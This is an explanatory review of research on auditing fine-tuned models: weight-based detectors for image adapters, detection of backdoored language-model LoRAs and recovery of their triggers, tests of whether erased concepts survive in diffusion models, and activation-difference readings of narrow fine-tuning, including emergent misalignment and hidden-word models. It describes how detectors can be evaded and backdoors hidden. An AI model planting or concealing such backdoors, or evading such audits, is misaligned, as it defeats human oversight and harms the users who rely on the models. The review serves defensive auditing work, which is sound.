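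Another test used 270 adapters trained on mixtures of adult and child faces, with the share of child faces ranging from 10% to 90%. The detector had not been trained on mixtures. Its probability for "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). The probability passed 50% when about 55% of the faces were children's, so a platform worried about adapters trained on a minority of such pictures would need a much lower cut-off, which would produce more false flags.

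The test closest to the neighbour's adapter concerned subjects tied to a trigger. The researchers trained 60 adapters to produce a certain age only after a rare token, and used ordinary pictures to keep their behaviour normal otherwise. This is a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that somebody has deliberately planted behind a trigger. The detector recovered the hidden age with an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 1.00 for 60 matching adapters that had learned age openly. For children it was 0.96 and for youths 0.68. (The paper compares 0.83 with a "chance floor" of 0.33, but guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the margin is smaller than it looks.)

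This is much better evidence about hidden triggers than PAIA's test with unrelated trigger words, because here the training included pictures meant to keep the behaviour hidden. However, the classifier seems to have learned from other adapters hidden in the same way. A moderator's detector would more likely be trained on open adapters, and this test doesn't seem to show how well such a detector would recognise a hidden subject.

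Ordinary tampering made almost no difference. The AUROC for age started at 0.992, stayed there when the researchers rescaled the weights or stored them at 8-bit precision, and fell to 0.990 at 4-bit. Random noise as large as the weights lowered it to 0.985. The result for rescaling follows from the mathematics. The result for noise is less surprising given that random noise spreads over every direction at once. In a layer with 768 inputs and 1,280 outputs, noise added to the full update, with entries as large on average as the update's, has an effect along any one direction of about 6% of the update's total size. Africa and colleagues report that two other evasion techniques were moderately effective, but have withheld the details.

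A more basic limitation is that the detector cannot check adapters that leave the attention layers unchanged, which were about a fifth of those in the survey. In a small test with 120 adapters, the same method worked just as well on the other layers of the image network, so a platform could build a second detector for those. Neither detector would work on an adapter that changes only the text encoder, and the researchers did not test any adapters of that kind.

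### Weights compared with activations

Africa and colleagues compared their detector with Gaussian probing at 1,024 probes, the largest number they tried.

| Task | Singular vectors (AUROC) | Gaussian probing (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Apparent age | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Animal genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |

Probing was better on birds, scenes and textures, and the singular vectors were better on age, animal genera, objects and land cover. Combining the two gave an AUROC of 0.993 to 0.995 on the seven categories. The gain is clearer when the classifier has to name a single category. On the 860 adapters with both kinds of data, balanced accuracy was 0.743 for the weights, 0.816 for probing, and between 0.88 and 0.90 for the combinations. The two methods evidently make different mistakes. A platform could run the weight-based classifier, which takes less compute,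 on every upload and use probing only for the doubtful cases.

Both methods belong to weight-space learning, a field that treats trained networks as data and tries to predict their properties, such as what they were trained on. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) compare it to analyzing unknown software, which an analyst can either read or run. Reading a network is hard because the order of its neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons together with all their connections changes every weight matrix involved but not what the network computes. Adapters for the same base model largely avoid this problem because the base model has already fixed the order, which probably helps explain why reading weights works so well on adapters.

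Reading the weights alone worked badly on the small networks that Kahana and colleagues studied, each of which encoded one picture of a piece of clothing. Simple statistics of the weights identified the type of clothing 42% of the time. Running each network on 128 random inputs and classifying the responses raised this to 86%. Their method, ProbeGen, which trains a second network to produce the inputs, reached 88%. If the gap between random and learned inputs is also this small for large image models, which is far from certain, Suriyakumar and colleagues lost little accuracy by not adjusting their probes.

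### What an age detector cannot prove about abuse

A perfect age detector would flag adapters trained on images of children, including those parents have made from family photographs. The score can't distinguish these from the adapters a platform is looking for. Africa and colleagues reasonably suggest using the score to decide which adapters to review first.

The obvious next step is to add a second detector, for sexual content, but it is unclear whether two axes that are each harmless can together identify the harmful combination. Every adapter in the experiments had a single subject. If an update has two unrelated parts with strengths 3 and 2, $u_1$ is the direction of the stronger part and contains nothing of the weaker one. Keeping each layer's three leading vectors would help capture both parts, and it also raised the AUROC slightly on single-subject adapters, from 0.979 to 0.985.

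We also don't know whether training on abuse images changes a model's weights in the same direction as training on portraits of children. Creţu and colleagues also used a stand-in, the child wearing glasses, but only to measure how easily a model combines two things it has learned separately. Here the stand-in has to change the weights in the same way as the real material, which is a stronger assumption. Africa and colleagues accept that their results don't guarantee anything about real abuse adapters.

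The organizations that hold the 126 abuse adapters from the Gaussian probing study could test whether reading weights also detects them. The test needs no graphics processor and generates no output, and the organizations would only have to report how many adapters the detector flagged. Until someone does this, the evidence that Gaussian probing works on abuse adapters is much stronger than the evidence that reading weights does, even though the two methods score similarly on harmless subjects.

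### Backdoored adapters for language models

People also share adapters for language models, where the usual worry is a backdoor. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a rule such as "when you see this token, write HACKED" is much simpler than an ordinary skill, so the weight change that encodes it should be concentrated in fewer directions.

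They measure this with five statistics of $\Delta W$: its largest singular value, its overall size, how heavy-tailed its entries are, and two measures of concentration,

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j, \quad \text{where } \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}.$$

For singular values of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the share $E$ is 0.63 and the entropy $H$ is 1.07. For four equal values, $E$ is 0.25 and $H$ is 1.39. Computing the five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer gives 20 numbers per adapter. The researchers trained a classifier on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. It made no mistakes on 50 new harmless and 50 new backdoored adapters for any of the three models.

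The test backdoors used the same two triggers as the training backdoors, "cf" and "Important update:". A perfect score therefore shows that the classifier recognises new copies of backdoors it was trained on, but it is little evidence that the classifier would catch a backdoor of a different design, which is what a moderator would face. The adapters also seem to have changed only the layer that the detector examines, whereas most real adapters change many.

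*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives more reason for caution. The adapters screen messages for attempts to manipulate another AI system, and the backdoored ones let through any message that begins with a certain citation of an internet standard. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one statistic, the standard deviation of the size of the weight change across the adapter's matrices, perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, its AUROC was 0.645, and the best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried reached 0.697.

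The reason was the random starting point of training. The backdoor shifted the statistic by about four times its normal variation between clean adapters on the small model, but by only a quarter of that variation on the larger one. Comparing against more clean adapters would not help, because the values for clean and backdoored adapters overlap. A classifier that combines 20 numbers might do better than any single number, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested no model as large as 7 billion parameters.

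Lelle also tried a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The original statistic failed there, with an AUROC of 0.556, but four others separated the two kinds of adapter perfectly. This result is weaker than it appears because there were only three adapters of each kind. A statistic unrelated to backdoors would separate them perfectly by chance, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, and Lelle lists ten statistics for this model. No single statistic worked on all three base models, so an auditor would have to retest the statistics on each new model. A test that ran the adapters on a fixed set of trial phrases carried over between models much better.

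### The aim of the training

A person can also make a language model worse without a trigger. In preference training, a developer shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better answer in each pair. Reversing the pairs trains it to favour the worse one. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, asks whether the weights show which kind of preference someone reversed.

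Paul made 38 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Some had reversed preferences about harmlessness and some about helpfulness, and ten were healthy. A classifier distinguished every pair of groups with an AUROC of 1.00. It relied far more on the directions of the singular vectors than on the sizes of the changes, much as the image detector did.

The healthy adapters were trained with a different method, plain imitation of good answers, so the classifier may have told them apart from the damaged ones partly by training method. The two reversed groups are a fairer comparison because they differ only in their data. But that test set had five adapters. All the adapters in a group also probably shared the same 200 training examples, so the classifier could have recognised those examples instead of the aim behind them.

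The classifier failed completely on a third kind of adapter, made by writing a change directly into the weights without training. It rated every one of these healthier than every adapter with reversed preferences. The adapters made without training produced only gibberish, so the failure may be due more to them than to the classifier, but it shows that a broken adapter can get a clean score.

Paul also compared the classifier's scores with how the adapters behaved. Adapters with reversed harmlessness complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, and healthy ones with 11.2%. Over 24 adapters, the rank correlation between score and compliance was 0.72, though most of this correlation comes from the gap between the healthy and damaged groups. Adapters with reversed helpfulness scored as high as the other damaged adapters but complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests. A high score therefore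 indicates unusual training but is a poor measure of how dangerous the adapter is.

### Recovering the trigger

The detectors described so far return a category or a warning. An auditor who suspects a backdoor would rather have the trigger, because typing it would confirm the suspicion at once. Most methods of finding a trigger run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) introduces a method that runs only the base model, which the auditor already trusts. It looks for the trigger in the input side of the weight update, whereas Africa and colleagues read the output side to find out what the update adds.

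1. Run the base model on every token in its vocabulary, each placed after a few neutral openings such as "In the year", and record the input $x_k$ that each early layer receives for token $k$. The auditor does this once per base model.
2. Subtract the weights of a harmless fine-tuned model from those of the suspect to get $\Delta W$.
3. For each token, compute $s(k) = \|\Delta W x_k\|$, the size of the response that the weight change produces to that token.
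4. Compute the same scores between pairs of harmless fine-tuned models, and convert the suspect's score into $z(k) = (s(k) - \mu(k))/\tau(k)$, where $\mu(k)$ and $\tau(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores.
5. Take each token's highest $z$ over the layers, and report the top token that has at least three letters and nothing else.

The method depends on the fourth step because some tokens respond strongly to any fine-tuning of a given base model. The raw scores from two unrelated harmless models had a correlation of 0.78. In an invented example, "capital" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in harmless models with a standard deviation of 0.4, while "ledger" scores 3.0 against an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. "Capital" has the higher raw score, but its $z$ is only 0.5, while that of "ledger" is 10. On three backdoors that Khilar tested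 both ways, the standardised scores found all three triggers and the raw scores found none.

Khilar's models answer questions about capital cities, but when the trigger is present they agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. One trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar had also trained the model on similar phrases that had no effect, such as "Quartz tally:", so the method could not succeed just by detecting that some opening phrase was special. The method found a token from the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. These backdoors used six different trigger phrases, each in two or three training runs.

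The auditor needs only about half a dozen harmless fine-tuned models, which need not have been trained on the same task. This is a considerable advantage over the classifiers, which require examples of backdoored models. The same score can also be used to flag suspect models. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at an unusually low learning rate. After a correction for the overall size of the weight change, it flagged no clean models and still detected every backdoor in that test.

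This method finds the trigger from a trace that training leaves in the early layers, but it does not locate the backdoor, because the model doesn't depend on that trace. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. An attacker who knew how the method worked could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

The conditions were also favourable. One in eight training examples contained the trigger, and training left the table that converts tokens into vectors unchanged. Khilar tested the full method only on models with at most half a billion parameters, and Lelle's results suggest that the trace of a backdoor can be much harder to find in a model with 7 billion.

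## Checking whether a concept removed from an image model is really gone

The audits described so far look for something that training added to a model, but developers also try to remove things. Concept erasure means editing a trained image model so that it no longer produces a given subject, such as nudity, a celebrity's face or an artist's style. This is much cheaper than filtering the training data and retraining the model, but someone then has to check whether the edited model can still produce the subject.

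*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur et al., 2024) describes two common methods for removing a concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new cross-attention weights directly, so that a celebrity's name might have roughly the same effect as "a person". Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) retrains the model until its noise prediction for the concept's name matches its prediction for an empty prompt. If the match is perfect, the model responds to the name by drawing whatever it would have drawn without a prompt. Neither method requires the model to lose the ability to draw the celebrity.

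### A blocked route or a missing ability

The obvious test, prompting the model with the concept's name, can't confirm that the concept is gone. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that an image model returns a coherent picture even for a meaningless prompt such as "asdf hjasfk". If the model draws something else when given the concept's name, it may therefore have lost the concept or only stopped responding to the name.

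Searching for adversarial wordings provides limited evidence about whether a concept is gone. A search may fail only because the developer has thoroughly blocked access to the concept through text, and some erasure methods train against such searches. A successful search can also mislead. Textual inversion, for example, adjusts the encoded vector of an invented word until the model reproduces pictures of the concept, so the vector may carry information from those pictures. *PROBE* (2026), which applies a similar search to video models with erased concepts, warns that the search can settle on things that merely accompany the concept.

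Lu and colleagues propose two accounts of what erasure does. Bayes' rule is a convenient way to see the difference. For a picture $x$ and a concept $c$,

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x).$$

Guidance-based avoidance interferes with how a prompt steers the model towards matching pictures, which corresponds to $p(c \mid x)$. It leaves the model's tendency to produce such pictures without a prompt, $p(x)$, much the same. Destruction-based removal lowers $p(x)$ itself for pictures of the concept. If a method only avoids the concept, the model should still be able to produce it in some other way. Removal should prevent the model from producing it at all, but will probably damage related concepts more.

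Lu and colleagues tested seven methods for removing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used ten objects, including churches, parachutes and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u retrains other layers of the image network. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the concept. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. RECE repeats a UCE-style edit to remove encoded prompts that could bring the concept back, and STEREO combines fine-tuning with a search for adversarial prompts.

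The table gives the percentage of pictures that a classifier recognised as the erased concept. In the last column, which covers other concepts, a high figure is good.

| Method | Name only | Textual inversion | Prompt search | Unfinished picture, 5 steps | Unfinished picture, 10 steps | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
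| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

All seven removal methods look successful when the prompt is just the concept's name. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, a prompt search that Yuan and colleagues also compared with PAIA, STEREO ranks first and RECE third. When the model has to complete an unfinished picture, STEREO drops to third and RECE to fifth.

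The methods' ranking changes less between tests than the paper's discussion suggests. Gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO are the best three under textual inversion and in every text-free test. They also do the most harm to other concepts, so general damage to the model could explain part of their success. It can't explain most of gradient ascent's success, because the model still scored 52% on other concepts after gradient ascent but at most 6.5% on the erased ones.

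### Giving the model part of the picture

For the "unfinished picture" columns, Lu and colleagues ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps with the original model and the rest with the erased model. A recognisable result shows that the erased model can still turn a rough layout into the concept. But the early steps determine the picture's broad structure, so part of the result comes from the original model. The low figures for gradient ascent suggest that the layout alone isn't enough to produce the concept, although a damaged model might struggle to finish any picture. A better control would be an undamaged model that was never trained on the concept, like the filtered models that Creţu and colleagues made.

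In a related test, inpainting, the auditor masks part of a picture of the concept and has the model fill the gap. A classifier identified the concept in 62% to 69% of the pictures completed by the edited models, against 78% for the unedited model. These rates may not mean that every removal method failed, because the classifier was applied to the whole picture, and the unmasked part of a church may be enough to identify it.

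A more useful score covers only the masked area and measures how well the filled-in part matches the concept's name. Scores ranged from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the unedited model. Task vectors scored 25.9, close to UCE, despite resisting textual inversion far better. In one example, the task-vector model filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*. It could have retained Van Gogh's style, or it could have continued the swirls around the gap, as a competent model might with an unfamiliar painting.

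### Changing the path of denoising

Another test prompts the model with the concept's ordinary name, such as "church", and adds extra random noise after each denoising step. If the removal only steered generation away from the concept, the noise may push it back. Random noise contains no information about churches, so if one appears in the image, that is good evidence that the model retained the concept.

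The size of the effect is harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues ran the test at seven noise levels and kept the picture that best matched the concept. If one try works 4% of the time, at least one of seven independent tries will work 25% of the time. The model can still produce the concept in that case, but the 25% is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see it. The extra noise also didn't always account for most of the effect. With UCE, a standard sampler that adds the usual amount of noise already gave 18%, compared with 22% with the extra noise.

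The paper sketches a proof that adding noise gives the concept a chance of reappearing. The proof assumes, among other things, that the edited model retains a weak trace of the concept, but the test is supposed to determine whether it does.

The final version of the study adds classifier guidance. Lu and colleagues train a small classifier to recognise the concept in partly denoised latents, then use its gradient to push each step towards the concept. According to PaperNotes' summary of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, this recovered 46% of concepts erased with UCE and 30% of those erased with task vectors, but only 6% with STEREO and 4% with gradient ascent. Combining guidance with added noise raised the recovery rate to 76% for UCE, almost the unedited model's level, and to 20% for STEREO.

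The test itself may well supply the concept here, because the classifier has learned what a church looks like and its gradient passes that information to the model at every step. Gradient ascent reached only 4%, so the classifier probably can't account for the full 46% by itself. Steering a model that never learned the concept would show how much of the 46% remains.

### What appears in the concept's place

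Lu and colleagues also examined what each model generates in response to the concept's name as the erasure gets stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one nearby substitute, while ESD produced varied pictures, much like those of a model without a prompt. This fits the two accounts. If guidance still works but the concept has become unlikely, the model should produce the nearest likely alternative, and if guidance has failed, its pictures should vary.

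However, a consistent substitute is weak evidence of removal. UCE can redirect a name to a chosen replacement, which would look consistent even if the model could still draw the original. Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance sometimes produces this pattern. The test also needs versions of the model erased at several strengths, which an outside auditor will rarely have.

None of these tests measures $p(x)$ directly. Measuring the model's denoising error on pictures of the concept, with an empty prompt, would come closer and wouldn't require generating any images.

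### Tests that can rebuild almost anything

An auditor can test for a concept without naming it by starting from a picture of it. Inversion runs the denoising process backwards to find starting noise that leads to that picture, and the erased model then generates from this noise with an empty prompt. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) found many such starting points for every picture of an erased concept. *M-ErasureBench* (2026) reports that this kind of test brought concepts back more than half the time in most categories. *TINA* (2026) presented its success as proof that current erasure methods only obscure concepts.

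The same group has since undermined that proof. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried inversion on a network with random weights, which cannot have learned anything, and got recognisable pictures of Taylor Swift. The information had come from the target pictures through the "noise".

Their remedy checks that the noise is as large as noise should be. If a picture's latent $z_0$ contains $D$ numbers, the expected squared length of its noisy version at step $t$ is

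$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2 = \bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)D.$$

With the random network, the latents became far too small. TINA+ penalises this. With the penalty, the three Taylor Swift examples shown in the paper failed a celebrity detector.

With the correction, TINA+ still recovered erased concepts far more often than text-based attacks. Averaged over eight erasure methods, it succeeded on 92% of the nudity tests, against 57% for UnlearnDiffAtk, and on 67% of the Van Gogh tests, against 47%. After erasure with STEREO, one of the best methods in Lu and colleagues' tests, TINA+ recovered churches 78% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk 10%. For three celebrities erased with STEREO, TINA+ succeeded between 46% and 94% of the time, while the text-based attacks never succeeded.

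These figures probably overstate what the erased models retained. The size check is a single number, and a latent can pass it while still containing most of a picture. TINA+'s results are also suspiciously even. Across eight ways of erasing churches, its success ranged only from 78% to 94%, while UnlearnDiffAtk's ranged from 4% to 98%. A narrow range would be expected if TINA+ mainly measured how well a working image model can rebuild a picture it is given. Photographs of someone the model has never seen, such as the neighbour, would be a harder control than a random network. If TINA+ could recover her face from unmodified Stable Diffusion, recovering Taylor Swift's from an erased model would be very little evidence that the model had retained it.

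Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) address this problem more carefully in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*. Their method, SAE-Audit, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents activations as a combination of a few active features. They find features that respond to the concept in the original model but less so after erasure, then add the original responses back while the edited model generates an image. As a control, they do the same with randomly chosen features.

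The concept returned in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method: 26 of the 28 involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted characters and logos. The total is generous, because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing layers for each combination and counted it if either worked. Individually, the two ways worked in 22 and 37 combinations. In a new test on cats erased with UCE, where the intervention was fixed beforehand, 7 of 48 pictures passed the detector, compared with none of the controls. The original test on the same combination had given 76%. On the newer model FLUX.1-schnell, a pilot with one concept gave 11 of 48 against 8 of 48, which is hardly a difference.

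Shi and colleagues also found that the added signal can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. They therefore describe the audit as measuring how the edited model responds to information from the original model, and leave open how much of the concept the edited model retained.

They also reran the added-noise test, allowing one try per picture. It succeeded 4% of the time on average and recovered the concept in only one of the 67 combinations. This suggests that Lu and colleagues' higher figures depend heavily on repeated tries, though it doesn't contradict their finding that some concepts survive.

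### Concepts that return after further training

People often fine-tune published models, which can unintentionally undo an erasure. Suriyakumar, who also led the work on Gaussian probing, and colleagues erased concepts with seven methods and then fine-tuned the models on other subjects. In the celebrity test, they erased 100 celebrities and then trained on pictures of different ones. The figures below, for Stable Diffusion 1.4, show how often the erased subject appeared when the prompt named it.

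| Method | Celebrities: before | Celebrities: after | Objects: before | Objects: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |

Some of these erasures, such as SalUn's on objects, had hardly worked to begin with. But EraseDiff went from almost perfect to almost useless. The effect was smaller for the character Iron Man, who never appeared more than 37% of the time after fine-tuning.

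The "unrelated" pictures still came from the same domain as the erased concepts. Training on other celebrities may restore a general link between names and faces that the erasure had weakened. Fine-tuning on landscapes might have a weaker effect.

UCE is an exception, because it was among the easiest methods to get round in Lu and colleagues' tests, yet fine-tuning barely affected it. A model can evidently retain a concept while the block on it survives fine-tuning, so an auditor who wants to know whether ordinary fine-tuning will bring the concept back has to fine-tune the model and test again. But stability doesn't help if the erasure failed in the first place. In the test on violent and other unsafe content, 65% of UCE's outputs were unsafe before fine-tuning and 67% after.

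Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the return with a simplified model that predicts the noise as $Wx_t$. They treat a concept as a set of directions and assume that erasure has made the prediction zero along them. If $\Sigma_t$ is the average of $x_t x_t^{\top}$, the gradient of the training error is

$$\nabla_W = 2\left(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,I\right).$$

Along the erased directions, the first term is zero and the second is not, so further training immediately changes the weights there. The researchers conclude that the concept will inevitably return to some degree whenever the new training overlaps with it. But the second term comes from the noise and is the same whatever the pictures show. If the new pictures contain nothing along those directions, the model learns to remove everything there as noise. That does not bring the concept back, so the experiments are much better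 evidence than the theory.

*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tried to restore erased concepts deliberately and found that small weight changes often brought them back, across six erasure methods including UCE. One of its two tests trains the model on a few pictures of the concept. This test has the same weakness as inversion, because a model can also learn a new subject from a few pictures.

An erased concept can return even when the prompt doesn't name it. After Suriyakumar and colleagues erased cars from a model and fine-tuned it on other objects, a request for an aeroplane sometimes produced a car. The erasure methods ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD each showed this fault in at least one test, so an auditor should also check the images a fine-tuned model produces for related subjects.

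## Comparing a fine-tuned language model with its original on unrelated text

Someone testing for an erased concept knows which concept to look for, but someone who downloads a customised language model may not know what to look for. Suppose a company wants to use a free assistant that a stranger made by fine-tuning a well-known open model and described only as "helpful". The company can run both models on the same text, but it doesn't know which text would show how they differ.

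An auditor may be able to use almost any text to find out what a model was fine-tuned on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that an auditor can often identify the subject from the shift. They call their method the Activation Difference Lens.

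### From activations to words

The auditor takes 10,000 random passages of web text, runs both models on them, and records the activations at the first five tokens, halfway up the stack of layers. For each of the five positions $j$, the auditor subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages over the $N$ passages:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\right].$$

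As in Gaussian probing, averaging cancels the changes that vary between inputs and keeps whatever fine-tuning added to all of them. For example, if the differences on two passages are $(2, 0.5)$ and $(2, -0.5)$, their average is $(2, 0)$. But here the auditor can interpret the result using just the two models, without labelled adapters.

The result is five vectors, and there are two ways to turn them into words. The simpler one, the Logit Lens, treats $\bar\delta_j$ as if it were the final vector from which the model computes next-token scores, and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

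The other method, Patchscope, uses the fine-tuned model itself to translate the vector into words. The auditor gives the model a short pattern that shows each item twice ("man" and "man", "1135" and "1135", "hello" and "hello") and ends in a question mark. At the middle layer, the software replaces the question mark's activation with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. Because the pattern makes the model likely to repeat what it has just read, its next-token probabilities indicate which words the vector resembles. The right scale varies, so Minder and colleagues try 30 scales and have another language model pick the one that gives the most coherent set of words. They also use three different patterns and keep only the words that rank highly under all three, because items from the patterns would otherwise appear in the list.

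Steering uses $\bar\delta_j$ directly, without translating it. A multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ is added to the activations at every position while the fine-tuned model answers an ordinary request. This exaggerates whatever fine-tuning added, much as image generators exaggerate the effect of a prompt. The researchers use roughly the largest multiple at which at least eight of ten answers are still coherent.

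The Logit Lens gave weaker results than Patchscope. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) suggests this is because the Logit Lens assumes that a direction in the middle of the network already has the meaning it would have at the end. The paper's method instead multiplies the difference $\bar\delta_j$ by a Jacobian $J_\ell$, which estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ would alter the final vector, and reads the product $J_\ell\bar\delta_j$. It also takes readings at every layer.

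### A model trained on false baking advice

One of the test models was Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their test models of this type on 40,000 machine-written documents of about 500 tokens each. The documents for this one presented bad baking advice as professional practice. They recommended heating the oven to 450°F, using butter straight from the freezer, adding a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and putting the hot cake in the freezer to cool.

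An auditor who knew none of this would run both models on the web passages and apply Patchscope to the differences. In the researchers' printed example, the word "Culinary" received 52% of the probability and the Korean word for "you" received 40%. The words "masterful" and "culinary", and the Korean words for "art" and "science", received much less. The researchers also asked the steered model for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. It produced the heading "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method" and the start of a recipe.

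They gave readings like these to an AI investigator, which concluded that the model had been trained in technical culinary instruction, with an emphasis on scientific terms. This conclusion scored 3 out of 5, the grade for identifying the exact topic and at least one of the false facts in general terms. The printed part of the conclusion doesn't mention that the advice is wrong. But an auditor who learns from the readings that the subject is baking can then use ordinary generative evaluation, such as asking the model how to bake a cake.

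### The test on 33 models

The researchers used 33 planted-behaviour models, built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as the baking advice or an invented account of Roman concrete. Six had learned to give bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice. Such training also makes a model behave badly on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Another six played a guessing game in which they had to conceal a word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences.

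GPT-5 acted as the investigator. One version received the word lists and steered answers, while another could only chat with the fine-tuned model and its original. A second language model, which knew the right answer, graded each conclusion from 1 to 5. A 2 meant the investigator had identified roughly the right subject. For the false facts, a 4 required identifying about a quarter of them in general terms or at least a tenth of them exactly, so one exact fact was enough for the set of seven about baking.

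| Investigator | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The paper's abstract describes this as more than twice the success rate on the broad objective and over 30 times the rate on specific details. The first ratio is reliable, but the second is less so because it divides by a rate of only 1%. That 1% presumably counts single runs, of which there were five per model, since one model in 33 would be 3%. When the researchers repeated the test once with a weaker version of GPT-5, the rates for specific details were 60% and 6%, a ratio of ten.

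That repetition also suggests that the advantage on the broad objective depends on the investigator. The chat-only investigator found the subject for 12% of the models in its weaker version and 39% in its stronger one, while the investigator with the readings did well in both versions. A better investigator may need the readings less. The readings were hardly needed for the guessing-game models, because their replies openly revealed the game. The cat model is the strongest evidence for the method, because the investigator identified it without sending any prompts and its training data contained no text about cats.

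In the main test, the auditor had the exact model that the fine-tuning started from. But an uploader may not name that model, or may have started from a chat model that is no longer available. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the pretrained model, the version before any chat training. The difference between the two models then includes the effects of all the chat training as well as the false facts. In tests on five false facts and two language models, the investigator's grades did not change significantly, although the word lists and steered answers became less clear. This result is useful to auditors because developers often publish the pretrained model. An auditor with neither version would first have to find a similar model.

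### Why the trace is there

Minder and colleagues regard the shift as a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, the model can reduce its error by favouring baking on every input, and training never penalises it for doing so in text on other subjects.

They tested this by removing the shift while the model processed text. For each activation, they replaced the component along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value and left the rest alone:

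$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

Suppose $\bar\delta$ points along the first coordinate, the original activation is $(1, 4)$, and the fine-tuned one is $(6, 5)$. Replacing the fine-tuned activation's first coordinate with the original's gives $(1, 5)$. Under the overfitting explanation, this replacement should make the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary web text.

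The first prediction held for all three models. The second held for two of them, from the Qwen and Llama families, but on Gemma the replacement slightly worsened predictions on web text too. The researchers explain that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that replacing any direction did some damage. Consistent with this, replacing random directions had a similar effect on Gemma's web text predictions but made almost no difference for the other two models.

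This shows that the shift helps with the training documents, but not that their uniformity caused the shift. Making the training data less uniform tests this more directly and also exposes the method's main weakness.

### What happens when the training data is mixed

The researchers kept the 40,000 false documents and added ordinary web text, up to two ordinary documents per false one. Even one ordinary document for every ten false ones substantially reduced the trace. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. With twice as many ordinary documents as false ones, steered answers were hardly more similar to the training documents than normal answers.

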